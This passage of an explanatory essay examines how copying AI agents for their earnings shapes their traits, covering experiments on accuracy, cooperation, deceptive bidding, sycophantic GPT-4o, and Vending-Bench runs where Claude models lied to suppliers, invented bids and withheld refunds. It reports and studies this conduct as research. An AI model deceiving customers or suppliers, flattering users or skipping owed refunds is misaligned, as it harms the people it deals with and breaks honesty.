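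But a client can still leave. If the vendor has given both firms trusting programs, a competing vendor can offer either firm an opportunist that would earn it an extra $225 a period. If the vendor has given them punishers, switching to the competitor's program would cost a client almost $200 a period. A vendor that wants to keep its clients therefore has a reason to sell programs that punish price cuts. If the German estimates apply to its clients, it also has a reason to sign up both stations on a street, since the average margin rises only when both adopt.

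## What happens when language-model agents are copied for their earnings?

The pricing studies mostly examine whether a firm would gain by switching to another program. Since 2024, several experiments have gone further, copying language-model agents according to their earnings and recording which kinds became common. Which kinds spread depends on what the market pays for, how many agents share the consequences of each decision, and whose earnings a copier can see.

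### One task, two payment rules

The simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues is the most direct of these experiments. They ran it ten times under each of two payment rules, and each run lasted 25 rounds. In every round, all twenty agents get the same problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936), and each receives 100 for an answer, right or wrong. Under the first rule, a wrong answer brings a fine of 500, so an agent breaks even when it is right 80% of the time. Under the second, there is no fine, but each token costs 1, so an agent breaks even when it uses 100 tokens per answer.

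The starting agents were right 37% of the time and wrote about 310 tokens. An agent with those averages loses a little over 200 a round under either rule and goes bankrupt in the fifth round.

| | Round 1 | Round 25, fines for errors | Round 25, charge per token | Round 25, random replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37–38% | 94% | 10% | 67% |
| Tokens per answer | 309–312 | 443 | 160 | 383 |

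By the last rounds, prompts in the market with fines included instructions to work step by step and double-check calculations. Prompts in the market with token charges included "You are a silent calculator" and "Do not write a single word". Agents there still submitted an answer every time, and nine out of ten answers were wrong. They were still losing money because they wrote 160 tokens on average and could afford only 100. With more rounds, the prompts would probably have become even terser.

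### Correlated traits

Accuracy fell in the second market even though nothing there penalised it. It is a correlated trait, one that changes under selection because it is tied to another trait that the market rewards. The researchers had switched off the model's separate reasoning mode, so it could work through a long multiplication only in the text it wrote, and a prompt that stopped it from writing also stopped it from calculating. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and tokens was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation was still 0.78 when replacement was random, so the link comes from the model, not the market.

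Suppose four agents write 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens and get 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of their answers right. The cheapest agent leaves two copies, the middle two leave one each, and the most expensive leaves none. Average length falls from 250 tokens to 175, and average accuracy falls from 40% to 25%, although accuracy did not affect which agents were copied. If all four had been equally accurate, average accuracy would not have changed.

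Pilgrim and colleagues chose a link that researchers already knew about, but others may be harder to foresee. They mention an earlier finding that training a model to write insecure code also made it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Most deployers pay for tokens, so many real agents face some pressure to be brief. A shop that keeps its cheapest sales agent may be choosing one that doesn't check the warranty before answering. An agent with a calculator could probably give brief answers that are also correct. The damage depends on the model and on whether anyone checks the answers.

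The researchers didn't test a market with both the fine and the token charge, but we can estimate roughly from their final averages that the accurate agents would lose 373 a round and the silent ones 510. The accurate agents would still have the advantage, although no agents would survive unless the payment per answer rose. If a token cost more than about 1.5, the silent agents would lose less than the accurate ones.

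### Selection or biased copying?

The last column of the table comes from the neutral version, in which earnings played no part. Accuracy rose there too, from 38% to 67%. The change is not statistically significant with only ten runs, but it suggests the model that rewrites the prompts tends to make them more careful. This would be a transmission effect in the Price equation.

In the market with token charges, selection had to overcome any tendency of rewriting to raise accuracy, and accuracy ended 57 points lower than in the neutral version. In the market with fines, rewriting may have produced part of the improvement. Final accuracy was significantly higher than in the neutral version, but token use was not. But this comparison probably overstates the effect of rewriting, because the neutral version replaced two agents a round, while the market with fines replaced fewer than one on average.

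The agents' family trees also suggest selection. In eight of the ten runs with token charges, all twenty final agents descended from a single founder. This never happened in the neutral version, where an average of between six and seven of the original twenty lines survived.

The design also rules out scheming, which would require an agent to know what the market rewards and adjust its behaviour in order to survive or be copied. Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote their prompts was given the payment rule or any feedback, so any given agent would have behaved the same way in all three versions. A developer who searched the agents for a plan to cut corners would have found none, because accuracy fell as a result of which prompts survived and were copied.

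### Agents that know they are competing

In an earlier experiment, the agents did know the rules. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), twelve agents play a donor game. In each round, one agent in a pair decides how much of its wealth to give away, and the other receives double that amount. The same two agents never meet again, but the donor can see how generous the recipient was in the previous round. After twelve rounds, the six richest agents survive, and six new ones read the survivors' strategies and scores before writing their own strategies. The process runs for ten generations.

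Average wealth rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, hardly changed with Gemini 1.5 Flash and fell with GPT-4o. In the example strategies that Vallinder and Hughes print, Claude's opening donation rises from 40% of its wealth in the first generation to 62% in the tenth, while GPT-4o's falls from 20% to 6%. All three models now have successors, so these rankings are weak evidence about current agents.

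Even with Claude, cooperation rose sharply in only three of the five runs. First-generation agents gave away 50%, 53% and 54% on average in those three runs, and 44% and 47% in the other two. This looks like the invasion barrier between open and closed agents, with a threshold somewhere near 50%, though five runs are too few to be sure.

It is less clear that selection caused these trends. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. These differences would move the average even if survival were random, and the experiment had no version with random survival to measure their effect. The agents also knew that only the best half would survive, so some of the change may have been deliberate strategy.

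### Groups of four and groups of 64

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulates 512 users who copy each other's AI assistants. Each user has one of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and one of two attitudes, collective or selfish. The model describes in words a strategy with that attitude, then turns it into code that plays 20-round games in groups of 4 or 64. The code receives the number of other players who cooperated in the previous round, but not their identities.

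After at least four games, each user compares earnings with one random other user and may copy that user's model and attitude under the Fermi rule. The copier gets a new strategy of the same kind, not the exact strategy that earned the money. Profit affects copying only moderately, since the largest possible earnings gap raises the chance from 50% to 73%. The simulation repeats these steps 2,000 times.

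In the public goods game, each agent keeps or contributes one unit, and the game doubles all contributions and shares them equally. In the collective-risk game, everyone receives two units if at least half the group contributes one. In the common-pool game, agents harvest a resource that regrows unless they take too much. The table shows total earnings on a scale from the worst possible result (0%) to the best (100%), and the final share of users whose assistants had the collective attitude.

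| Game | Earnings, groups of 4 | Collective users | Earnings, groups of 64 | Collective users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 40% | 4% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 18% | 23% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 56% | 15% | 19% |

The 23% in the collective-risk game is about as low as a group can score without wasting contributions. The worst result occurs when contributions just miss the threshold, so a group of 64 in which nobody contributes still scores 24%.

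Small groups do better partly because agents bear more of the consequences of their own actions. In the public goods game, an agent that contributes one unit gets half a unit back in a group of four, so it loses 0.5 units, compared with 0.97 in a group of 64. In the common-pool game, one greedy harvester among three restrained ones reduces the next round's full stock by 16%, while one among 63 restrained ones reduces it by less than 1%.

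This can't be the whole explanation, because even in groups of four, an agent that always contributes still earns less on average than one that never does. Willis and colleagues suggest that group selection is the deciding factor. Some small groups happen to contain only collective agents, and these groups do so well that others copy their members. This requires agents to respond to what the others in their group do.

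Suppose some agents in the public goods game contribute in the first round and then continue only as long as everyone else does, while the rest never contribute. In a group of four conditional contributors, each earns 40 units over 20 rounds. If a free-rider replaced one of them, contributions would end after the first round and the free-rider would earn only 21.5. In mixed groups, a conditional contributor loses just half a unit by contributing in the first round. Conditional contributors therefore earn more on average than free-riders once they make up about 30% of the population. In groups of 64, they would need to make up about 95%, because almost every group would otherwise contain at least one free-rider.

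The models' actual strategies were more varied, but Gemini's typical collective strategy was close to this rule. The example also fits Willis and colleagues' finding that raising the number of games from four to sixteen made almost no difference to cooperation. If cooperation survived only because some users were lucky with their groups, playing more games should have reduced it, because the luck would average out.

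An agent's model could matter more than its attitude. In the common-pool game with groups of four, 84% of users ended up with Gemini, about half of them with the selfish attitude. When copying was four times as sensitive to earnings, selfish Gemini agents made up 87% of the population, and total earnings rose from 91% to 94%. Gemini's selfish strategies harvested carefully enough in small groups to preserve the resource. In the public goods game, the same increase in sensitivity cut the share of collective agents from 40% to 18% and total earnings from 65% to 49%.

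### When copiers see only their own group

Small groups can also have the opposite effect. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) studied five models in a different collective-risk game. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If they contribute less than 120 in total, they may lose everything they have kept. All six face the same risk, so whoever contributes least has the highest expected earnings in the group.

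Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost always contributed exactly 2 units each round. Qwen3-235B usually did the same for nine rounds, then contributed nothing in the last. If five such Gemini agents play with one such Qwen agent, the total is 118 and the group misses its target. With a 90% risk of losing everything, each Gemini agent can expect to keep 2 units and the Qwen agent 2.2. If the Qwen agent had made its last contribution, all six would have kept 20. Withholding it reduces the Qwen agent's expected earnings by almost nine tenths, but they are still higher than each Gemini agent's.

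Huynh and colleagues used measured earnings to simulate copying under the Fermi rule. When the whole population was a single group of six, Qwen became the most common model at every risk level. At 90% risk, a model drawn from the resulting mix reached the target in 47% of games when playing with copies of itself, compared with 76% for a model picked at random. In a population of 30 with randomly mixed groups, Qwen remained the most common at low risk, but Gemini became the most common at medium and high risk. This change from Qwen to Gemini occurred in populations as small as seven or eight agents.

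This resembles the case of the firm that raised its output from 30 units to 40, which looked successful to its direct rivals but unsuccessful to firms elsewhere. In a larger population, some copiers see Gemini agents whose groups reached the target. Population size also changes which groups form and how easily a newcomer takes over, so the choice of comparison may not explain the whole difference. But the users in Willis and colleagues' groups of four compared themselves with all 511 others. Small groups seem to protect cooperation when copiers can see how other groups are doing, but to undermine it otherwise.

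Copying whole groups favors cooperation even more. Huynh and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Celiktemel and colleagues in which cooperation collapsed when prompts were selected for individual success but persisted when selection was between groups.

Copying high earners can also fail because the damage comes later. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), agents fish in a shared lake, and those that overfish look successful until the fish run out. Their societies lasted 16.2 rounds on average when agents could neither learn from higher earners nor vote on a common rule, 17.6 when they could only learn, and 27.1 when they could only vote. The effect of learning from others varied, and it sometimes helped when the agents started out altruistic.

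### Pairs of agents

Cooperation does well when agents interact in pairs. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, asked four models for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, using three styles of prompt. Each population started with four agents of each attitude, and agents reproduced according to their earnings until only one attitude was left. The cooperative attitude won most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt style, and the neutral one in the other two. The aggressive attitude won between 2% and 27% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance.

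In a pair, an agent can respond directly to whoever mistreats it. Two cooperative agents earned about 3 per round with the standard prompt. An aggressive agent could earn 5 against a cooperative one, but averaged only 1.1 to 2.4, depending on the model, because its partner soon stopped cooperating. In an anonymous group of 64, an agent that stopped cooperating would also hurt everyone who had cooperated.

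Random errors weaken this defence. When eight of the twelve agents started out aggressive and each move had a 10% chance of being reversed, between 52% and 77% of runs ended with only aggressive agents. From that starting point, chance alone would produce this outcome in 67% of runs. Only three of the twelve combinations exceeded that figure, so the errors mostly removed the advantage of cooperation without giving aggression much of one.

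Prompting Claude Sonnet 4.6 to criticise and rewrite its own strategies also raised the share of runs won by the aggressive attitude, from 2% to 23% in the version with equal starting numbers and no errors. A deployer who uses this method to improve an agent's performance may also make exploiting others more profitable.

### Agents that read each other's code

Agents might cooperate more easily if they could inspect each other's plans. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had the model Kimi K2 write programs that can read the opponent's program while they play. Before each rewrite, the model also sees the opponent's previous program and the results so far. They gave each agent one of three instructions: maximise your score, maximise it without deceiving or exploiting anyone, or maximise it using deception where that helps. They then measured the average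 earnings for every pairing and put these averages into the replicator equation.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both the cooperative and the deceptive type were stable once common, so the winner depended on the starting mix. In the Coin Game, where two players collect coins on a grid and each loses two points when the other takes a coin of their colour, the plain score-maximisers took over. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation did better in the first game because a program that reciprocates cooperation and punishes defection takes only a few lines there, while the Coin Game also requires planning movements around the grid. If they are right, a cooperative disposition is more likely to spread in markets where cheating is easy to recognise and respond to.

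The deceptive agents did not earn much more than their opponents in either game, but a type can be stable without high profits. The analysis uses only ten runs per pairing, and small errors in average earnings could change which types appear stable. No agents were copied, and the equation assumes that each pairing's earnings stay the same as the mix of types changes.

### What the simulated markets leave out

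None of these experiments has real customers. In the market with token charges, wrong answers earn money indefinitely, whereas real customers buying arithmetic answers would soon leave. Buyers of medical or legal advice might take much longer to notice errors, so the simulation is most relevant to services whose quality is hard to check.

The agents in these studies also trade little with each other. Pilgrim and colleagues' agents never deal with each other, and the others play games with fixed rules and assigned partners. A real firm can refuse to deal with a supplier that cheated it, or write penalties into a contract. The poor results in groups of 64 may therefore be too pessimistic for markets where firms know who they are dealing with. Those results apply better where many anonymous agents use the same resource, as when AI companies' crawlers overload small websites.

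In the study by Willis and colleagues, users can switch for free and know each other's models, attitudes and earnings. Real firms have to pay for a change, and they usually know much less. A version in which earnings influenced copying only a quarter as much gives some idea of how these differences might matter. In the public goods game with groups of 64, the collective share then ended at 23% instead of 11%, and total earnings at 19% instead of 4%. Part of this improvement comes from random changes, which matter more when earnings matter less. Groups of four still did far better, at 71%.

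The simulation also runs for 2,000 rounds of copying, which would take 167 years if firms reconsidered their agents once a month. Willis and colleagues present their results as the direction in which copying pushes a population, not as a forecast of how long the change would take.

Most of the models in the recent studies are small and cheap. Huynh and colleagues chose theirs partly because firms that run thousands of agents may well use such models. The strongest models could behave differently. They might write strategies that protect cooperation in larger groups, or exploit partners in ways that smaller models miss. They would also be more likely to work out from prices, invoices and complaints what earns money in their market, and could then change their behaviour before any deployer had copied a prompt.

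## Does honesty pay well enough to spread?

In the market with token charges, agents grew less accurate partly because no customer could take their business elsewhere. Real customers can, so an agent that overclaims, meaning that it promises more than it can deliver, risks losing business when they find out. Overclaiming spreads if

gain per sale > chance of detection × business lost when detected

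Suppose an overclaiming agent earns 20 more per sale than an honest one, but each customer who finds out costs the shop 150 in future profit. If 10% of customers find out, the expected loss is 15 per sale, so overclaiming still earns 5 more and spreads. Honest agents do better once the chance of detection exceeds 20/150, or about 13%.

The loss of 150 might represent a customer who would have brought in a profit of 15 a month for another ten months. A shop has little to lose by overclaiming to a tourist who will never come back, unless the tourist warns others. Price wars also weaken the penalty. If a price war cuts the monthly profit per customer from 15 to 5, the loss falls to 50, and overclaiming to gain 20 is worthwhile at any detection rate below 40%. Aggressive pricing, which customers like, can therefore make honesty less profitable.

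Mistaken complaints also reduce the penalty for overclaiming. Suppose 20% of misled customers leave, but so do 7% of customers who got what the agent promised. Overclaiming then raises the chance of losing a customer by only 13 percentage points and the expected loss by 19.50, so it pays again.

### Copies that spread before the penalty

The condition compares totals, but a copier sees only the results so far. Suppose each shop makes 100 sales a month and customers detect 20% of overclaims, six months after the sale. For the first six months, a shop that starts overclaiming earns 2,000 a month more than an honest one. After that, it still gains 2,000 a month on new sales but loses 3,000 a month on earlier ones, so it earns 1,000 a month less than the honest shop.

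Owners who compare last month's profits will copy the design during those six months, and the new copies' early profits will then hide the damage by raising the average. The average overclaiming shop earns more than the honest ones as long as more than a third of overclaimers started within the last six months, which is the case whenever their number grows by more than about 7% a month. Growth must eventually slow because the number of shops is limited, but by then most of them may have adopted the design. An owner could avoid this mistake by looking only at shops that had used the design for more than six months.

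A firm that closes or changes its name before the penalty arrives avoids it. Even when the penalty is immediate, overclaimers can look better than honest firms if each firm makes few sales. If each firm signs one contract a month, four out of five overclaimers go undetected in a given month and rank above every honest firm, so firms that follow the imitate-the-best rule will copy them. Traders who place orders they intend to cancel, a practice called spoofing, also weigh an immediate gain against an uncertain later penalty.

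### Lemons and reputation

Sometimes a false claim costs the seller who made it almost nothing, because all sellers share the damage. George Akerlof described such a market in his 1970 paper on "lemons", American slang for bad used cars, where sellers know the quality of what they sell but buyers don't.

Suppose a good product costs 60 to supply and is worth 100 to a buyer, while a poor one costs 20 and is worth 40. All the sales agents describe their products as good. If half of them are telling the truth, buyers will pay up to 70, so sellers of good products earn 10 and sellers of poor ones earn 50. Firms copy the more profitable design, and as poor products spread, the price falls. Once fewer than a third of products are good, buyers will pay less than 60 and honest sellers lose money on every sale. In the end, every firm sells poor products for 40 and earns 20, although each good product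 would have created twice as much value.

Reputation helps by making the seller who made the false claim bear more of the loss. It also increases the business lost when a claim is exposed, because one customer's bad review can drive away many others. But reputation is a weaker deterrent when sellers have little future business to protect. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, cite evidence that negative feedback about eBay sellers rises by 44% before they leave the site.

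### Bidders that rewrote their own strategies

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied a market in which buyers never learn the truth, so the chance of detection is zero. In each of 50 scenarios, two AI bidders compete for a contract. Each bidder knows its own skills, costs and speed, but the client sees only what the bidders write. In one scenario, a clothing brand wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder needs 21 days and the other needs at least $6,500, so neither can truthfully promise to meet both requirements.

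The researchers had six models each take part in a bidding session, reflect on the result and rewrite their strategy once. All six won more often afterwards. When allowed to misrepresent itself, Qwen3-Max-Preview raised its win rate from 0.12 to 0.56, and the share of its statements that contained a falsehood rose from 70% to 82%. Without such permission, GPT-5 raised its win rate from 0.06 to 0.48, and the share of its statements that contained a falsehood rose from 64% to 78%.

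It is less clear that deception caused the extra wins. Every model had already deceived the client in at least 84% of sessions before rewriting its strategy, so there were hardly any honest bidders for comparison. Qwen's number of separate false claims per session also barely changed, from 3.88 to 3.82, so its new strategy must have improved in some other way too. The size of the increase is also hard to interpret, because the client has to choose one of two bidders, yet their starting win rates add up to no more than 0.16 for any model.

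GPT-4o played both the client and the auditor who counted the lies, so one model's blind spots could affect both measures. In a sample of 50 sessions, human experts agreed with 96% of its choices as client, which suggests that people would fall for the same pitches. But neither GPT-4o nor the experts saw the finished work, whereas a real client would find out on day 15 that there was no online shop.

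Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, but their experiment doesn't test this, because it has one agent revising its own instructions instead of a population of competing designs. A smaller test, with ten scenarios and advice not to lie, comes closer. Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract after receiving this advice, but it still made more than five false claims per session, so its success is weak evidence about whether honesty pays.

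The results on new tasks matter more for copying. The researchers tested strategies that agents had developed in one scenario on nine others. Gemini and Qwen won every time with strategies from the version that encouraged deception. With its strategy from the version that discouraged deception, Qwen won only two thirds of the time. A promise to meet every requirement can be reused with any client, whereas an honest pitch depends on what the firm can do. If this holds outside the simulation, a prompt that leads to overclaiming could spread across industries more easily than an honest one.

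### Training on what customers prefer

Even when a developer wants honest sales pitches, selecting the ones that sell can make them less honest. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) told two small open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, to write sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon and to stay true to the product description. Twenty simulated customers compared two pitches for each product, and El and Zou trained the model on the one most of them preferred. They did the same with election speeches and social-media posts.

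The table covers a version of the training that also taught the models to predict the audience's comments. The last column is the trained model's win rate against the untrained one, minus 50 percentage points.

| Share of texts with the problem | Model | Before | After | Relative change | Wins above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales pitches | Llama | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14% | 5.9 points |
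| | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.27% | +40% | 0.5 points |
| Speeches with invented figures | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26% | 4.9 points |
| | Qwen | 5.70% | 7.23% | +27% | 3.0 points |
| Posts with invented figures | Llama | 7.78% | 5.53% | −29% | 2.4 points |
| | Qwen | 1.66% | 4.79% | +189% | 7.5 points |

Training without the comments raised Qwen's rate of misleading pitches further, to 1.43%, although its sales improved by less than 0.1 points. Llama made up figures in its social media posts less often after both kinds of training, even though the posts became more popular.

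The relative changes make the problem sound larger than it was. A 14% rise in Llama's misleading pitches means about one more in every 300. Three runs of the automated check on the untrained Llama gave rates of 1.76%, 2.54% and 2.54%, so the measurement varied by more than the increase. But misleading pitches again became more common with both models and both kinds of training when El and Zou repeated the experiment with a different set of simulated customers, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

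The researchers also asked people to choose between pitches from the untrained Llama and the trained one. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 pairs, or 56%. Even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a certain win, that would explain only about 0.3 of the 6 percentage points above an even split. Unless the automated check missed a great many false claims, most of the improvement came from something else, such as livelier writing.

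Misrepresentation therefore seems to be a correlated trait here, as accuracy was in the market with token charges. If so, a developer could filter out the false claims and keep almost all the extra sales.

### A chatbot that users liked too much

User approval has already led a company to release a less honest model. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

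Before the release, OpenAI tried the new version of GPT-4o on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but some expert testers had doubts about its behaviour. Willison (2025) argued that OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the test results over the experts. OpenAI explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", such as users' thumbs-up ratings (quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025).

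The harm from flattery is also delayed. A user can enjoy praise for a business plan today and learn next year that the plan was bad. A vendor that chooses between versions after a short test measures the benefit of flattery before most of the harm appears. OpenAI reversed this update within days because the flattery was so obvious. A model that sounded only slightly too certain might do just as well in user tests and stay in use much longer.

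### Top earners in a simulated vending business

Some of the best-known examples of profitable dishonesty come from Vending-Bench, a simulation by the AI testing company Andon Labs. An AI agent runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year, dealing with suppliers and customers, and its score is the money it has at the end.

Futurism reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 finished with just over $8,000 on average, compared with just under $5,500 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Opus 4.6 falsely told a supplier that it was a loyal customer buying more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, and got a 40% price cut. According to Claude World, the model's review of the year listed unpaid refunds as a strategy that had "saved hundreds of dollars". Claude Opus 5 later averaged a record $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model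 invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

Other results don't fit the pattern. In a version with several competing machines, Claude Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds, but GPT-5.5 beat it without such tactics. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) attributes this account to Sam Altman, who had an interest in the result because he runs OpenAI, but he was citing Andon Labs. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a competitor's prices, yet a short summary by Distill Intelligence says the model underperformed.

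Claude Opus 4.8 earned less than Opus 4.7 in a test by Andon Labs, but greater honesty may not be the only reason. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model had dropped most of its predecessors' bad practices, apart from occasional price-fixing. Andon Labs suspects that memory was part of the reason for the lower earnings. At its highest effort setting, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, so it had to condense its notes more than twice as often and probably forgot more. At a lower setting it did much better, though still not as well as Opus 4.7.

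These models differ in skill as well as honesty, so we can't tell from their rankings how much the lies earned. A better test would run the same model with and without a strict rule against deception. Lies probably account for only a small part of what an agent could earn. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000 a year, nearly eight times what Opus 4.6 made. The simulation favours dishonesty in one respect, because the score doesn't count any business the agent would have lost through lying after the year ended.

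### Markets that punish false claims

A penalty can reduce false claims even if nobody checks whether they are true. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that write product listings for competing merchants. Although the agents were told to be honest, their fabrication rate was between 63% and 80% when they were under pressure to win sales. When AI buyers were given an honest listing and one with invented features for the same product, they chose the one with invented features at least 80% of the time.

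The simulated marketplace has data only on complaints, including mistaken ones from satisfied buyers. Its penalty lowers a seller's rating when complaints exceed the usual level, and sellers with lower ratings make fewer sales. This protected buyers by reducing the worst offenders' sales, while honest sellers lost none. Rating rules that made no allowance for mistaken complaints reduced honest sellers' sales by between 4% and 11%.

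Lost sales alone barely changed what the agents wrote. They became more honest only when a short note after each fall in their rating suggested that they reconsider what might have caused it. The note didn't mention honesty, but in the version where agents kept the lesson in memory, it cut fabrication by about 60 percentage points for the two models that had lied most. Market selection doesn't need such a note, because a deployer can replace an agent that is losing sales with one that sells more, even if the agent never works out why.

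Yang and colleagues also assume that buyers examine a trusted seller's claims less closely. In their model, a misled buyer is about 4.6 times less likely to complain about a seller with a perfect rating than about one with the lowest rating. If the chance of detection were 40% for a seller with no reputation, it would be less than 9% for the most trusted one. If a lie gained 20 and getting caught lost 150, the seller with no reputation should be honest, but the most trusted one could profit from lying. Other firms are likely to copy the most trusted seller, so they might adopt an agent whose overclaiming is profitable only for a firm with that reputation.

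Lei and colleagues compared ratings alone with ratings plus a financial guarantee, using GPT-4o for both buyers and sellers. An honest sale of a high-quality product earns the seller 4, and passing off a low-quality product as high-quality earns 6. With the guarantee, a seller can stake 8 on a claim and loses the stake if a buyer successfully challenges it. Lying then earns 2 more than honesty but risks losing 8, so it pays only if fewer than a quarter of deceived buyers challenge the seller.

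| | Ratings only | Ratings and guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Transactions | 357 | 462 |
| Counterfeit transactions | 46 | 14 |
| Sellers' profit | 1,234 | 1,625 |
| Buyers' gain | 776 | 1,485 |

With ratings alone, only about 13% of sales were counterfeit, although lying earned more per sale. Ratings may have deterred some sellers, or GPT-4o may simply be reluctant to cheat. Yet when the researchers asked sellers in this market about their plans, all of them planned to exploit the final rounds, and about 63% of answers included a plan to return under a new identity. Lei and colleagues ran each version only five times, but on average the guarantee made both sides better off, and buyers bought more when they could trust the claims.

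The guarantee worked less well when sellers received messages about a price war. Counterfeit transactions then averaged 8, compared with about 10 in the market with ratings alone. The platform still set all the prices, so the agents were responding to the messages and not to a fall in margins.

Reputation can also reward agents for knowing their limits. *Strategic Self-Improvement for Competitive Agents in AI Labour Markets* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2025) simulates a freelance market in which clients see only an agent's price and reputation. Agents can bid for jobs or spend time improving their skills, and their reputation depends on how well they did earlier jobs.

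| Type of agent | Average earnings | Reputation out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted to assess itself, watch rivals and plan | 634 | 4.7 |
| Prompted to think, act and observe in turn | 537 | 4.5 |
| Prompted to think step by step | 419 | 4.6 |
| Simple program that always bids on one skill | 352 | 4.4 |
| Simple program that seeks the best-paid jobs | 174 | 3.9 |

GPT-5 powered the first three types, so the differences between them come from their prompts. In a further test, self-assessment helped more than watching rivals or planning. An agent that knows what it does badly can avoid jobs that would damage its record. The program in the last row ignores its own skills and takes on work it may not be able to do, which is the closest thing to overclaiming in this market. It earned the least and had the worst reputation.

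None of these agents could lie about finished work, so the simulation gives only indirect evidence that honesty pays. Among the three GPT-5 types, reputations were also too similar to explain the differences in earnings. Still, honesty could be more valuable for AI agents than for people, because software can take on many jobs at once, while a human freelancer with an excellent reputation has limited hours. When Chiu and colleagues let agents do more jobs at the same time, those with the best reputations captured a larger share of the work, so they would have had more to lose from a scandal. But this depends on what clients value. When clients cared mainly about price, agents bid lower and average skill fell.

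## Do exploitable agents disappear?

Whether exploitable agents disappear depends mostly on whether their deployers bear the losses. An agent that makes exaggerated claims makes money only if somebody believes it, and a hard bargainer needs somebody who gives way. The agents on the losing side might be expected to disappear, because an agent that keeps losing money has less to spend and deployers have no reason to copy it. Economists call the general form of this argument the market selection hypothesis.

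### A bet on a biased coin

The argument works best in an example that *The Market Organism* adapts from Blume and Easley (2006). Two investors with $100 each bet repeatedly on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The first correctly believes the chance of heads is 60%, and the second believes it is 50%. Both want to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, so they divide their money between heads and tails in proportion to their beliefs. After each toss, they split the whole pot in proportion to how much each bet on the side that came up.

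In the first round, the stakes on heads are $60 and $50. If the coin lands heads, the first investor gets 60/110 of the $200 pot, or $109, and the second gets $91. If it lands tails, they get $89 and $111. Each head therefore raises the first investor's wealth relative to the second's by 20%, and each tail lowers it by 20%. In logarithms, the average gain per round is

0.6 · ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.02

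After 100 rounds with 60 heads, the first investor has about 7.5 times as much as the second, or 88% of their combined money. Bad luck can leave the first investor behind, but the chance of that falls from 18% after 100 rounds to less than one in a thousand after 1,000.

The market's implied chance of heads becomes more accurate over time. It is the average of the two investors' beliefs, weighted by wealth, and it rises from 55% to almost 59%. Blume and Easley show that the investors' shares of wealth change exactly as a statistician's probabilities for two competing theories would after each toss. If nobody holds the correct belief, the investor whose belief is closest to the truth wins, but prices stay wrong.

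Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, and Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the argument beyond coin bets and logarithmic utility. If investors are equally patient and can bet on every event that matters to them, those with accurate beliefs drive out the others, whatever their attitudes to risk.

### How mistaken investors survive

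An investor with less accurate beliefs can still end up richer by reinvesting more. Suppose the investor who knows the coin's odds reinvests 95% of their wealth each round and spends the rest, while the other reinvests 98%. After 100 rounds with 60 heads, the mistaken investor has three times as much as the accurate one. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes a model by Dutta and Radner in which firms that maximise the expected value of dividends keep so little money in reserve that a run of losses eventually bankrupts them. A firm with a worse agent but larger reserves could outlast them.

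The result can also fail in incomplete markets, where investors cannot bet on some of the events that matter. If optimists push up the price of an asset, well-informed investors may reasonably decide that saving is poor value and spend more now, which shrinks their share of wealth. Markets for AI agents are very incomplete. For example, an investor who knows that a shop's purchasing agent is easy to fool usually cannot buy a security that pays out when the agent overpays.

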